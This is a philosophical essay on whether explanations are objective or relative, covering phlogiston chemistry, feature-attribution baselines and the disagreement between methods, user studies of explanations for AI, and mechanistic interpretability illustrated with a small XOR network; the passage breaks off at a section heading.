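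His example is the rainbow. Descartes thought that light travels instantaneously, yet he explained its bending by saying that it moves faster in water than in air. Both claims are false and they are hard to reconcile, but he correctly explained why the main bow appears about 42 degrees from the point opposite the sun, which depends on the shape of the drops and on how much water bends light. Descartes's account also applies to glass drops, for which Christiaan Huygens calculated a bow of about 25 degrees in 1652. Newton added that the amount of bending depends on colour. Thomas Young later used the size of the drops to explain the faint extra arcs inside the bow, while believing in a fluid ether that physicists have since abandoned. Saatsi concludes that understanding of the rainbow grew throughout, although these men disagreed about what light is.

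Saatsi does not discuss phlogiston, but one can apply his test to it. Stahl's followers knew that most calces become metals when heated with charcoal but not when heated alone. They also knew that a candle burns longer in a larger jar. These dependences are real, and Lavoisier kept them. The simple version of the theory was wrong about weight, and it could not easily explain why the calx of mercury turns back into metal without charcoal. Saatsi would therefore say that phlogiston chemists understood something about burning, but that nobody should have believed in phlogiston for that reason. He adds to agreement the requirement that the dependences hold in the world.

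This works less well in chemistry than in optics. Someone can calculate the angle of a rainbow without deciding what light is, but Stahl and Lavoisier were arguing about what tin and its calx contain. Anyone who says that the weight of the calx depends on how much oxygen the tin absorbs is already saying that oxygen exists. Saatsi tells realists to interpret each quantity in an explanation only as far as the explanation requires, but for oxygen even this minimal interpretation includes the existence of a substance. He also admits that we cannot reliably tell which parts of our present explanations are false, so his realism is more useful for judging past theories than for deciding what a working chemist should believe.

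### What Priestley was talking about

Priestley breathed his "dephlogisticated air" and reported that his chest felt light and easy afterwards. If the name means "air without phlogiston" and there is no phlogiston, he seems to have been talking about nothing. Philip Kitcher argues that the name did refer to nothing when Priestley used it for whatever remains after phlogiston is removed from air, but that it referred to oxygen when he used it for the gas he had made and breathed. Much of what Priestley said about that gas was true.

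This helps a realist explain how a theory with a false central claim could produce so many true claims. Critics reply that Kitcher sorts the uses with hindsight, since Priestley did not think the name had two meanings. Kitcher can accept this, because what a word refers to may depend on what its user was in contact with as well as on what he believed. On his account, agreement about a name is a sign that the thing named exists only if the agreement rests on contact with that thing.

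Contact with a real substance does not make the theory true, though. In the 1780s Priestley believed he had phlogiston in a jar, and by Kitcher's reasoning, "phlogiston" referred to hydrogen when he used it for that gas. It does not follow that tin contains hydrogen or that charcoal is nearly pure hydrogen. Priestley was right that the jar contained something, and right about several of its effects, but wrong that the same substance makes metals shine and leaves every burning body.

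## A refused loan: how the comparison chosen changes the explanation

Stahl's followers could not look inside a piece of tin to see whether it contained phlogiston. A lender can look up the formula its computer uses to score applicants, yet people can still give different explanations of why it refused someone a loan. Suppose the formula is:

score = 4 × income − 3 × debt

An applicant has an income of 1 and a debt of 2, in units of £20,000, so she scores −2. The lender requires a score of at least 2, so it refuses her.

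Most feature attribution methods divide up the difference between her score and that of a baseline, the person or group chosen for comparison. The average applicant has an income of 1 and a debt of 1, and scores 1. Her income is the same, so it contributes nothing to the difference, and her extra unit of debt contributes −3. The average approved applicant has an income of 3 and a debt of 1, and scores 9. Her income is 2 units lower than that, which contributes 4 × (−2) = −8, and her debt again contributes −3. The formula and her application are the same in both comparisons, but debt is the only reason she scores below the average applicant, while income is the main reason she scores below the average approved applicant.

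Programmers often use a baseline of zeros, which here means an imaginary person with no income and no debt. Her income then counts in her favour:

| Baseline | Baseline's score | Contribution of her income | Contribution of her debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No income, no debt | 0 | +4 | −6 |
| Average applicant | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Average approved applicant | 9 | −8 | −3 |

These rows do not contradict one another. Her income is above zero, equal to the average and below that of approved applicants, and anyone can accept all three facts.

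*The Explanation Game* (2019) treats attributions as contrastive explanations. It finds that existing methods differ because each uses a different reference group, and it recommends that the person who wants the explanation choose the group to fit their question. This is close to van Fraassen's view that a why-question includes a set of alternatives, but the applicant has to specify more than the alternatives. "Why was I refused rather than approved?" has the same two alternatives whichever reference group she chooses, so she also has to say which other people she is comparing herself with. Her question is then what Gijsbers calls a contrast of parallels: "Why did I score −2 when approved applicants score 9 on average?"

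*GFGE* points out that a refused applicant may also want to know whether the decision was fair and what she could change to get a different one. The table does not directly answer either question. She could reach a score of 2 by raising her income from 1 to 2 or by cutting her debt from 2 to about 0.67. That answer requires no baseline, but it depends on the lender's threshold.

### Sharing out the credit

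Subtraction is enough for this formula because income and debt act separately. When the effect of one feature depends on another, many methods use a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's gains among its members. One adds the features one at a time, notes how much each addition changes the output, and averages the result over every possible order. For feature i the formula is:

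φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i. d is the total number of features, |S| is the number in S, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are known. SHAP, a popular family of methods, uses this rule.

But a trained model needs a value for every feature, so someone has to choose values for the unknown ones. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe three common methods. The single-reference method takes the unknown values from one fixed baseline. The interventional method draws them from a reference population, whatever the known values are. The conditional method draws them only from cases that match the known values.

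Suppose a model simply outputs x₁ and ignores a second feature, x₂. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁, and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. For a case where both are 1, the values of v are:

| Known features | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the interventional version, adding x₁ raises the output by 0.5 in either order and adding x₂ never changes it, so x₁ gets 0.5 and x₂ gets 0. In the conditional version, whichever feature comes first raises the output by 0.5, and the second adds nothing because its value is already known from the first. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.25.

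The interventional version suits someone who wants to know which inputs the model uses, while the conditional version suits someone who wants to know how much they can learn about the output from each feature. Suppose x₁ records which of two districts an applicant lives in, and x₂ records whether the applicant belongs to an ethnic minority that lives in only one of them. A lender could truthfully report that ethnicity contributes 0 to its scores, and a regulator could truthfully reply that ethnicity predicts those scores perfectly.

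Each version also has drawbacks. The interventional calculation runs the model on combinations that never occur, such as x₁ = 0 with x₂ = 1, where a trained model may behave erratically. The conditional calculation requires estimates of how the features are related, and it gives credit to features that the model ignores. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the features are independent. *GRANITE* (2026) also finds that dependence between features can make explanations disagree even when the model contains no interactions, and it searches for regions of the data where explanations agree.

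Replacing the model with one that outputs x₂ would leave every prediction on real cases unchanged. The interventional credits would become 0 and 0.5, while the conditional credits would stay at 0.25 each. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) studies models like these, which make the same predictions but receive different attributions, and traces the difference to the family of formulas each model comes from. An explanation of the lender's formula may not apply to a rival's, even if both lenders would refuse the same people.

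### Disagreement in practice

The standard study of how often this happens is *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), based on interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that methods disagreed. Nearly all of them thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. They counted it as a disagreement when the most important features, their order or their signs differed. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. The table above shows that changing only the baseline can change a sign, so such a conflict may disappear once both baselines are known.

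Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods. LIME fits a simple formula to the model's outputs for slightly altered inputs, and KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values. The other four use gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes with each input. On a neural network trained on seven features of each criminal defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. The methods generally disagreed more on loan applicant data with 20 features, and more still on news text, where each word is a feature.

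Plain gradients consistently disagreed with integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline to the actual input. One possible reason is that a gradient measures the effect of one more unit, while integrated gradients measures how much the units the applicant already has contribute to her score. In the loan formula, the gradients are 4 for income and −3 for debt, so income looks more important. With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives +4 for income and −6 for debt, so debt looks more important.

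For images, the results also varied with what counted as a feature. LIME and KernelSHAP both scored whole regions of a picture and ranked those regions almost alike, with a correlation of 0.90. Two gradient methods that scored individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001. Because the two figures come from different methods, they do not isolate the effect of using regions, but they do show that there is no single rate at which methods disagree.

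In an online study with 25 participants, Krishna and colleagues asked which of two conflicting explanations people would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and another method, Gradient × Input, in only 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned the theory behind a method or how recent it was, and another third concerned whether the explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition is risky because it favours explanations that show the model relying on whatever the user expected. Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of respondents (12 of only 14) either used an arbitrary rule of thumb or did not know how to resolve disagreements at work.

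More recent papers mostly try to explain the disagreement or make use of it. *Position* (2026) argues that the stability of an explanation is a property of the model and the method together. It cites work on medical images in which the same explanation method gave more repeatable results with one network than with another. *XALIGN* (2026) treats disagreement as a source of insight into a model. This is right for the loan, because the change from 0 to −8 shows the applicant that her income is ordinary among people who apply but low among those who succeed.

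Sarpong and Commey go further, writing that when two methods differ, it usually makes no sense to ask which is correct, because the answer depends on which mathematical requirements one prefers. This is too strong when someone has a definite question. Another unit of income would add 4 to the applicant's score, so if she wants to know that effect, an attribution of 0 is the wrong number to use, however well it meets other requirements.

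### What the impossibility theorems prove

People often use attributions in this way. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, mention a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an entry requirement had no effect on patients' survival. They prove that such inferences can be no better than guessing for any method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would get on its own.

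Two hypothetical lenders look only at income. Lender A's score equals income. Lender B's score is 2 minus income for incomes up to 2, and then rises by 3 for each further unit. Both give an applicant with an income of 1 a score of 1, and an applicant with an income of 3 a score of 3. If we use the richer applicant as the baseline, any complete method must give the poorer applicant's income an attribution of −2 at both lenders. But half a unit of extra income would raise her score to 1.5 at lender A and lower it to 0.5 at lender B. She cannot tell from the attribution whether earning slightly more would help.

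Lender B's formula is absurd, but a neural network can represent it. The main theorem generalises the example to any two ways a model might respond to small changes in a feature. If the class of models is rich enough and the baseline includes cases outside the range of those changes, any attribution could have come from a model that responds in either way. So no rule that uses only the attribution to determine which way a model responds can guarantee better results than a coin toss across all such models.

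This result is about the worst case, and attribution methods might do better on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets: five tabular, including one on credit approvals, and three of images. They used each method to judge whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods such as plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

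Because the loan formula is linear, the theorem does not apply to it. The applicant falls 2 units short, so she can divide −8 by −2 to recover the weight of 4. Even so, she would be wrong to conclude from the minus sign that more income would hurt her, or from an attribution of 0 that income does not matter.

These theorems from Bilodeau and colleagues do not prove that disagreement between methods is mathematically unavoidable, although Sarpong and Commey take them to show this. SHAP and integrated gradients agree exactly about lenders A and B, and both leave the applicant unsure. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, which applies even to very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes assigning credit to groups of features instead.

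Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing it by running the model on altered inputs. They calculate that, for a model whose output never changes abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect the influence of ten pixels of a watermark more than 90% of the time, without false alarms. The theorems therefore don't support the idea that a model's behaviour is relative to a perspective. Whether more income would raise the score is a fact about each lender's formula, but the attribution measures something else.

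### Sorting methods by their philosophy

*Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* offers a more radical account of why methods differ. It claims that small technical changes can move a method from one philosophical paradigm to another, a term it takes from Thomas Kuhn. It illustrates this with four methods that all send gradients backwards through a network to produce a heat map of an image:

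| Method | What it assumes about explanations | How its inventors justified it | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | They exist, and people can know them fully. | By calculation from the model itself | Logical positivist |
| Grad-CAM | They exist, but people can study them only from some standpoint. | By checking whether the heat map falls on the object | Contemporary realist |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | They exist only in the human mind. | By showing that the pictures look right | Interpretive |
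| Integrated gradients | They exist only relative to a reference point. | By arguing that the method has desirable properties | Postmodern |

The paper also classes SHAP as realist, on the grounds that it takes its comparisons from the training data and so leaves the user no choice. But if we give SHAP and integrated gradients the same single baseline for the refused applicant, both produce −8 and −3, so it is hard to see how one result could be realist and the other postmodern. Using the training data as the baseline is also a choice. If the average income and debt in those data are both 1, a lender that uses this baseline will report 0 and −3.

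The contrast between gradients and integrated gradients is no stronger. A gradient needs no baseline, but it depends on the units. If the lender recorded income in units of £2,000 instead of £20,000, the weight on income would fall from 4 to 0.4, and debt, at −3, would look more important. Her income would still contribute −8 compared with approved applicants, because it would now be 20 units lower instead of 2. In this respect integrated gradients, the "postmodern" method, is less relative than the gradient, the "positivist" one. A number that relates two things, as the −8 does, can still be a fact.

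The justification column is more useful because it records the different standards people use to accept an explanation. Grad-CAM's inventors wanted heat maps that locate the object. If a model recognised cats by the sofa behind them, an accurate map would highlight the sofa and fail that test. A researcher looking for a model's mistakes should therefore not use a standard that rewards maps for highlighting the cat.

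The paper concludes that scientists who use DeepLIFT, another method that requires a reference, contradict its inventors' assumptions. But a scientist can state the reference and still use the method. The paper also concedes that the boundaries between its paradigms are not always clear, and that later work may justify a method in a different paradigm. That concession weakens the conclusion considerably, because the paradigm label then describes the article that introduced the method more than the method itself.

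### What stays fixed once the comparison is stated

Someone who rejects relativism can reply that the applicant's three attributions differ only because they answer three different questions. Once she has chosen approved applicants as her baseline, the attribution is −8 regardless of anyone's interests. Räz (2024) defends a view of this kind in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*. He accepts that the audience, the purpose and the contrast affect which explanation is appropriate, but he thinks it goes too far to let context also decide what counts as an admissible answer. Kitcher and Salmon raised the same objection to van Fraassen. If someone asks which similar applications the lender would have approved, a good answer must be based on where the model divides approvals from refusals.

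The reply is correct for the loan, but in general the questioner must state more than a baseline. Suppose another lender multiplies an applicant's income by the value of her collateral. Both are 1 for the applicant and 0 for the baseline, so her score is 1 and the baseline's is 0. The Shapley rule gives each feature 0.5, because it averages over both orders of adding them, and the feature added second always adds the whole score. Integrated gradients gives the same result along a straight line from the baseline to the applicant. But if we raise income from 0 to 1 first and then raise collateral, collateral gets all the credit.

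The model determines that she needs both, but the rule for treating features equally is what gives each half the credit. The formula contains no fact about how much of the score is really due to income, much as there is no fact about how full a nuclear level is independent of how the forces are written. Sarpong and Commey therefore propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution. Once those are stated, the number follows by arithmetic.

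Räz also warns that stating a contrast can hide what most needs explaining. When a lender tells the applicant which changes would have led to approval, it takes its own model for granted. She may want to know why the lender uses that model, or whether a simpler one would do. A lender can also choose the comparison that suits it. If it doesn't want to admit how much it favours high earners, it can truthfully compare her with the average applicant and mention only her debt.

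She does not always have to choose a comparison, though. Räz points out that for a sufficiently simple model, the whole formula is a full answer. From "4 × income − 3 × debt" she can work out how much her income and debt contribute relative to any baseline, and the effect of any change. For a network with millions of weights, the full description would overwhelm her, so somebody has to select what to include. Much of the relativity in these explanations therefore comes from the size of the models and the limits of human attention.

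### Agreement between methods as a test

A user who has a large network and no readable formula needs another way to judge an explanation. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose that people should trust an explanation only if different methods agree on it. They quote the biologist Richard Levins, who wrote that "truth is the intersection of independent lies". As with the phlogiston chemists, agreement is good evidence only if the methods are prone to different errors.

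Schuster and Boge set out two criteria. Explanatory robustness requires different methods with the same goal to explain the same output in the same way, within some tolerance, and different outputs differently. Explanation method robustness requires each method, taken by itself, to give similar explanations for similar cases and distinct ones for distinct cases. They require both because several methods could agree and all be wrong.

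Several methods for making heat maps lack explanation method robustness. One study that Schuster and Boge cite compared heat maps for trained networks with maps for networks whose weights were still random. Most of the methods produced very similar maps for both, so those maps could not have shown much about what the networks had learned. Another found the opposite failure. Adding a constant to every input left the predictions unchanged but altered several kinds of heat map, although similar cases should get similar explanations.

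How much agreement proves depends on what "the same goal" means. If it means only explaining an individual decision, then the attributions of 0 and −8 for the applicant's income fail the test, although both are correct. If it also includes using the same baseline and the same way of filling in missing features, SHAP and integrated gradients must agree about the loan for mathematical reasons. Their agreement is then no better evidence than the agreement among chemists who all assumed that a flame is something leaving the burning body. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between methods an objective when training a model. The resulting model may be easier to explain, but because training rewarded the agreement, it is not independent evidence that the explanations are right.

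Lenders A and B respond to extra income in opposite ways, yet every complete method gives them the same attribution, which violates the demand for distinct explanations. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that every complete and linear method fails in this way for some pairs of models. Schuster and Boge allow a weaker version of their criteria that permits occasional failures, within tolerances that depend on the context. Users with different tolerances could then disagree about whether to accept an explanation, even if they ask the same question about the same model.

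Schuster and Boge admit that consistency does not guarantee that an explanation is correct. The studies they cite show that explanations that fail the criteria are less trustworthy, but not how often explanations that meet the criteria are correct. They suggest finding out with benchmark models whose correct explanation researchers already know. Each benchmark would have to specify the comparison as well as the model, since the correct contribution of the applicant's income may be +4, 0 or −8 depending on the comparison.

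## One explanation, two audiences: what readers' background knowledge changes

A lender could explain a refusal to both the applicant and its own data scientist by saying that the applicant's income contributed −8 to her score. The data scientist knows that the figure compares the applicant with approved applicants. The applicant may take the minus sign to mean that earning more would have lowered her score. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) studied such differences by showing the same explanations to people with and without a background in AI.

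### Three robots with one program

The first group consisted of 96 undergraduates taking an AI course at an American university. The second consisted of 83 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who reported no knowledge of programming or AI. Nobody was over 25, and the groups had similar levels of education.

Participants imagined that they were trapped under a dome on another planet and depended on robots to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. They watched videos of three robots succeeding and failing at this. The robots made identical moves and differed only in what they displayed on the way:

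- The first gave a reason for each move in everyday English.
- The second only announced the move, as in "I will move right".
- The third displayed a row of numbers without labels.

All three ran the same program, which had learned its task by a method called Q-learning. The program keeps a table with a number, the Q-value, for each action a in each situation s, and picks the action with the highest number. During training it revises the number after every move:

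new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (highest Q in the next situation) − old Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward for the move, α sets how fast the program learns, and γ sets how much later rewards count. The table keeps only the latest number, so nobody can tell from a value of 50 whether it came from a guaranteed reward of 50 or an even chance of 100. The third robot's display therefore showed what determined each move, but not why the program had come to rate one move above another.

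The English reasons came from a separate translation program, which produced what a person might have said while making the same move. They were plausible but not guaranteed to match the calculation behind the move.

Participants ranked the robots by how understandable, intelligent and friendly they seemed, how much confidence they inspired, and whether they deserved a second chance after failing. The students ranked the robot that gave reasons above the other two on all five measures. The online workers clearly preferred it to the announcing robot only on friendliness.

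The groups differed most over the other two robots. Across all five rankings, the students' odds of giving the number robot a higher rank were about twice those of the online workers, and on understandability they were almost nine times as high. The students still found the announcing robot easier to understand than the number robot, but they judged the number robot more intelligent. The online workers ranked the announcing robot above the number robot on everything except intelligence, where they had no clear preference.

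### What each group read into the numbers

Many students took the numbers as a sign that the robot was following an algorithm and was therefore logical. Some expected to be able to find faults with them, even though they did not yet know what the numbers meant. Only a small minority worked out that each number stood for an action and that the robot took the action with the highest number. Some online workers were confused by the numbers and concluded that anything so hard to read must come from a superior mind.

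The online workers valued the announcing robot because its words matched its moves, which reassured them that it was working properly. One student complained that the same robot gave no explanation.

Ehsan and colleagues conclude that both groups had unwarranted faith in numbers. Anyone who thought the number robot more intelligent was mistaken, because all three robots ran the same program. Participants' backgrounds help explain why they believed this, but did not make the belief true for them. The students' hope of finding faults is harder to dismiss, because the numbers are useful, though only to someone who has learned to read them. Someone who knew which number belonged to which action could predict the robot's next move, but not discover why training had favoured it.

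The experiment is limited evidence about expertise. Researchers cannot assign people a background at random, so students and online workers may differ in other ways, such as familiarity with technology. Rankings do not measure comprehension, and nobody asked participants to predict what a robot would do next. The robots' programs were also far simpler than the language models that can now write such reasons.

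### Feeling informed and being informed

Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, tested comprehension directly. They showed 410 human resources managers in Germany a dashboard, copied from a real product, that ranks job applicants. It gave the first-placed candidate an A grade despite a much lower skill match than the candidates below, without explaining why. Each manager saw this version first, and then a version with one of three randomly assigned explanations: a list of important features, counterfactuals, or the ranking criteria.

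The managers then judged five factual statements about each version, answering "yes", "no" or "you can't tell". Guessing would give an average of 1.67 correct answers. The table shows the average number of correct answers before and after the explanation, grouped by the managers' self-rated AI literacy. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

| Explanation added | Low literacy | Medium literacy | High literacy |
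|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35* |
| Counterfactuals | 2.93 → 2.36* | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| Ranking criteria | 2.73 → 2.17* | 2.68 → 2.20* | 2.48 → 2.04* |

The managers also rated how trustworthy, transparent and useful each version seemed, and all three explanations raised these ratings. The ranking criteria raised them from 2.85 to 3.11 on average but lowered the number of correct answers at every level of literacy. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* recommends counterfactuals for people who use a model's outputs or are subject to its decisions. Kalff and Simbeck found no clear benefit from them at any level of literacy, and managers with low literacy did worse.

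Some of these changes may have other causes. No group saw the plain dashboard twice, so tiredness could account for part of the decline. Chance may have exaggerated the one large gain, because that group started from an unusually low score of 1.98, while the other two high-literacy groups scored 2.29 and 2.48 on the same dashboard. Managers who rated their literacy highly also did worse on the plain dashboard than those who rated it low, so the two literacy levels may differ in confidence as much as in expertise.

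In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) had a language model write commentaries on charts from five XAI methods. The 128 participants saw charts with and without the commentary. On five-point scales, they rated their understanding 0.35 points higher and their trust 0.26 points higher when the commentary was included. Ratings rose most among those with the least previous exposure to XAI. Among the recruiters, by contrast, ratings rose significantly only at medium and high literacy. However, only about 30 recruiters with low literacy saw each explanation, so that study could easily have missed a modest effect. The form of an explanation may also matter, since a commentary can teach a novice how to read a chart. But Truss and colleagues measured only perceived understanding, and the recruiters' ratings rose even when their answers got worse.

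### Understanding in place of explanation

In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2019) proposes that researchers stop seeking explanations of opaque models in the traditional sense and ask instead what it takes for people to understand them. One reason is that he thinks explanations of these models cannot meet Hempel's requirement that explanations be true. Understanding may require less. On a moderate view, only the central claims must be true, and the philosopher Catherine Elgin goes further, describing useful idealisations as "felicitous falsehoods". For example, "the robot heads for the food unless lava is within two squares" might be wrong about a few situations and still let the stranded explorers predict nearly every move.

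His other reasons concern the audience. A physics student can work towards the best explanations that physicists have, but nobody expects a parole officer who uses a risk model to become a computer scientist. Trust also involves deciding whether to act, and that decision depends on what a person stands to lose. Two explorers might understand a robot equally well, but only one might be willing to rely on it.

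The argument about truth is open to challenge. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher hold that a complete list of a network's weights, together with the input, explains the output by deduction, however long the list is. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, replies that the weights are particular facts about one model, whereas Hempel required general laws, and that people cannot make sense of how the weights connect input to output. Both points are fair. He adds that nobody can verify which of many equivalent networks produced an output. That may be true for someone who has only the training data, but a company that runs the network has its weights on file. A true account is therefore available, but not one that people can follow. The limits of human understanding support Páez's proposal better than the claim that a true account is unavailable does.

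Páez defines understanding by a person's success in using the system, not by whether they feel they understand it. By his standard, a recruiter who feels better informed but misreads the ranking has not understood it. He holds that a simplified model need only be "true enough", but he also criticises van Fraassen's theory of explanation for lacking any objectivity.

### Explaining as an activity

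Rune Nyrup and Diana Robinson keep the word "explanation" but tie it to an audience and its purposes, a view they call explanatory pragmatism. Roughly, a system is explainable to an audience if someone can give them the information they need to draw the inferences their purposes require. The same system may therefore be explainable to an engineer but not to a patient.

In *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0*, Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues (2026) revise the framework using activity theory, which studies what people do through their goals, tools and communities. They treat explaining as an interaction between people rather than a transfer of information, and apply the idea to feature attribution, interface design and AI lessons in classrooms. On this approach, the lender's −8 is one tool in a conversation. The applicant could ask whether a higher income would have helped, and the lender could correct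 her reading of the minus sign.

Nyrup and colleagues argue that the quality of an explanation depends on how well it fits the participants' goals, tools and contexts, as well as on technical properties such as faithfulness to the model. This accounts for the robot experiment fairly well. The announcements helped the online workers, who wanted to check that a robot was working, but were of little use to the students, who wanted to repair it.

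### Two threats to objectivity

Räz accepts that explanations must suit people, but sees two threats to their objectivity. One is that an explanation depends on the people who have to grasp it. If each person's grasp decided what counted as an explanation, explanation would be subjective. In science, he says, the consensus of a community decides this instead, though a community can also be wrong.

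The other threat is loss of factual truth. The full history of a model's output would be true but too long to follow, so whoever explains it has to leave some facts out and usually also idealise, which means deliberately distorting others. Making an explanation easier to grasp therefore tends to make it less true, and Räz thinks neither threat can be avoided completely. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin recommends using models simple enough to read in full. Räz agrees when they predict as well as more complex models, which recent results suggest they can for tabular data. When they predict less well, they lose some of the truth about the world instead.

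The problem is worse for laypeople. A shortened explanation can mislead them if nobody says what it omits, but listing the omissions overloads them again. Räz suggests giving them a sketch and an expert to guide them, which is expensive. A language model might guide them more cheaply, but the readers who most need its help are the least able to notice its mistakes.

### From different readers to relative explanations

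What an explanation conveys, whether it is true, and whether somebody understands it are separate questions, so these experiments do not establish that explanations are relative to their readers. The third robot gave everyone the same accurate numbers from the program's calculation, but few people understood them. The first robot gave reasons that were easy to follow but could have been false about the calculation.

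A pragmatist can accept this and still say that a text explains something only to those who understand it. Explanation is relative in that sense. A letter in German informs only readers who know German, but whether its contents are true doesn't depend on who reads it. The two groups also had different questions and different standards for accepting an answer. Of the four things that may depend on context, those two varied here, and truth did not.

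The views differ more clearly when a false explanation satisfies its audience. Suppose a robot stops and displays "I am waiting for the boulder to pass", and the explorers are content with this answer. A boulder is coming, but the program's table ranks waiting highest in that square whether or not a boulder is coming.

For Craver, the boulder does not explain the stop, although the robot has explained it to the explorers in the everyday sense, as Jon did with his black holes. Van Fraassen would also reject the answer if the explorers had asked what led the robot to stop, because the boulder did not make it stop. Räz would say that the explanation is easy to grasp but not well enough grounded in fact.

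On Páez's account, whether the false reason does harm depends on what the explorers do next. It does none if they only need to know that the robot will stay put for a moment, but if they expect it to set off once the boulder has passed, they will be wrong. A moderate who requires the central claims to be true would deny that the explorers understand the robot in either case, because the false claim is the central one. Someone who does not require truth at all can object only when the explorers' plans fail.

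Explanatory pragmatists have to say whose goals count. A false but comforting explanation of a robot is useless to explorers who want to predict what it will do, but it serves a manufacturer that wants to keep them calm. Nyrup and colleagues include faithfulness among the things that make an explanation good, but the false explanation might still count as good if fitting people's goals could make up for being unfaithful. Counting only the audience's goals would exclude the manufacturer's, but explorers who can do nothing about the robot may want comfort themselves. To rule out the false explanation in that case, a pragmatist has to require some minimum of faithfulness whatever the audience wants.

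## Inside neural networks: whether there is one correct account of the mechanism

An explanation can be faithful only if it matches something in the system. The robots' program was a table, so an engineer could look up whether the boulder made the robot stop. Anyone with a neural network's weights can read them too, but there are too many to take in. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* therefore look for an algorithm, a sequence of simpler steps that describes how a network gets from its input to its output. Many assume that a network has one such algorithm and that they only have to find it.

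Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend a realist view of the search for a network's mechanism. They hold that a network that does well on new data already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which they call its *ur-explanation*. It consists of the computations the network carries out on its learned representations. Like Salmon and Craver, they want explanations to be ontic, which means mentioning only real entities. They also want explanations to trace causes step by step without gaps.

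### Matching the steps

An explanation is *behaviourally faithful* to a network if it gives the same outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a stricter standard, calling an explanation *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that its intermediate values at each layer closely match the network's activations (the numbers that layer's units produce) over some range of data. For example, suppose a pupil works out 7 × 8 by doubling 28. The explanation "she knows it by heart" correctly predicts her answer, 56, but gets the steps wrong.

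Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that networks contain ur-explanations by adapting the realist's claim that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Networks predict new cases very well, and they say this would be miraculous if the networks' representations corresponded to nothing in the world. They apply the same argument to a researcher's explanation of the network. If the explanation predicts the activations at each layer, and the activations behave as representations should when altered, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the explanation did not roughly match the ur-explanation.

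They also claim that the ur-explanation is unique and refer to an appendix for the argument, but there they only assert uniqueness in a single sentence, which does not follow from the rest. An explanation's success is a reason to think it has got something right, but two different explanations can both succeed, as the two models of the nucleus did.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that human theory enters at every stage, from stating the problem to interpreting the result. They also accept the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and add that someone has to choose how to measure precision. These choices affect what counts as a close match in their own definition. They could reply that a network has one ur-explanation, which people describe in more or less detail, like a coastline on maps of different scales. This reply works as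 long as the descriptions do not conflict.

### A network small enough to check

XOR is a logical function of two inputs that is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and otherwise 0. A network can compute it with two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, a + b)

h₂ = max(0, 2a + 2b − 1)

output = 3h₁ − 2h₂

| Inputs that are 1 | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 3 | 0 |

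To describe this network in terms of logic gates, we have to decide which activations count as "on". If we count h₁ as on from 1 upwards, it is an OR gate, because it is on when at least one input is. If we count h₂ as on only at 3, it is an AND gate. The network then computes "OR but not AND", which is XOR. But we could instead count h₁ as on only at 2, making it the AND gate, and h₂ as on from 1 upwards, making it the OR gate. This description also gives the correct output for every input, although it swaps the roles of the two units.

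An intervention can show whether h₁ is the OR gate or the AND gate. We run the network with one input on, then replace the value of h₁ with 2, its value when both inputs are on. If h₁ is the OR gate, it was already on, so the output should stay on. If h₁ is the AND gate, we have just switched it on, so the output should go off. The output is now 3 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 4. If we count anything above 0.5 as on, the output has stayed on, so h₁ is the OR gate.

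Researchers call this an interchange intervention, and they score a description by the share of these tests it passes. Six combinations of values for h₁ and h₂ never occur naturally. The description that treats h₁ as OR predicts the output correctly for all six, while the other description predicts it correctly for none.

### How many descriptions pass

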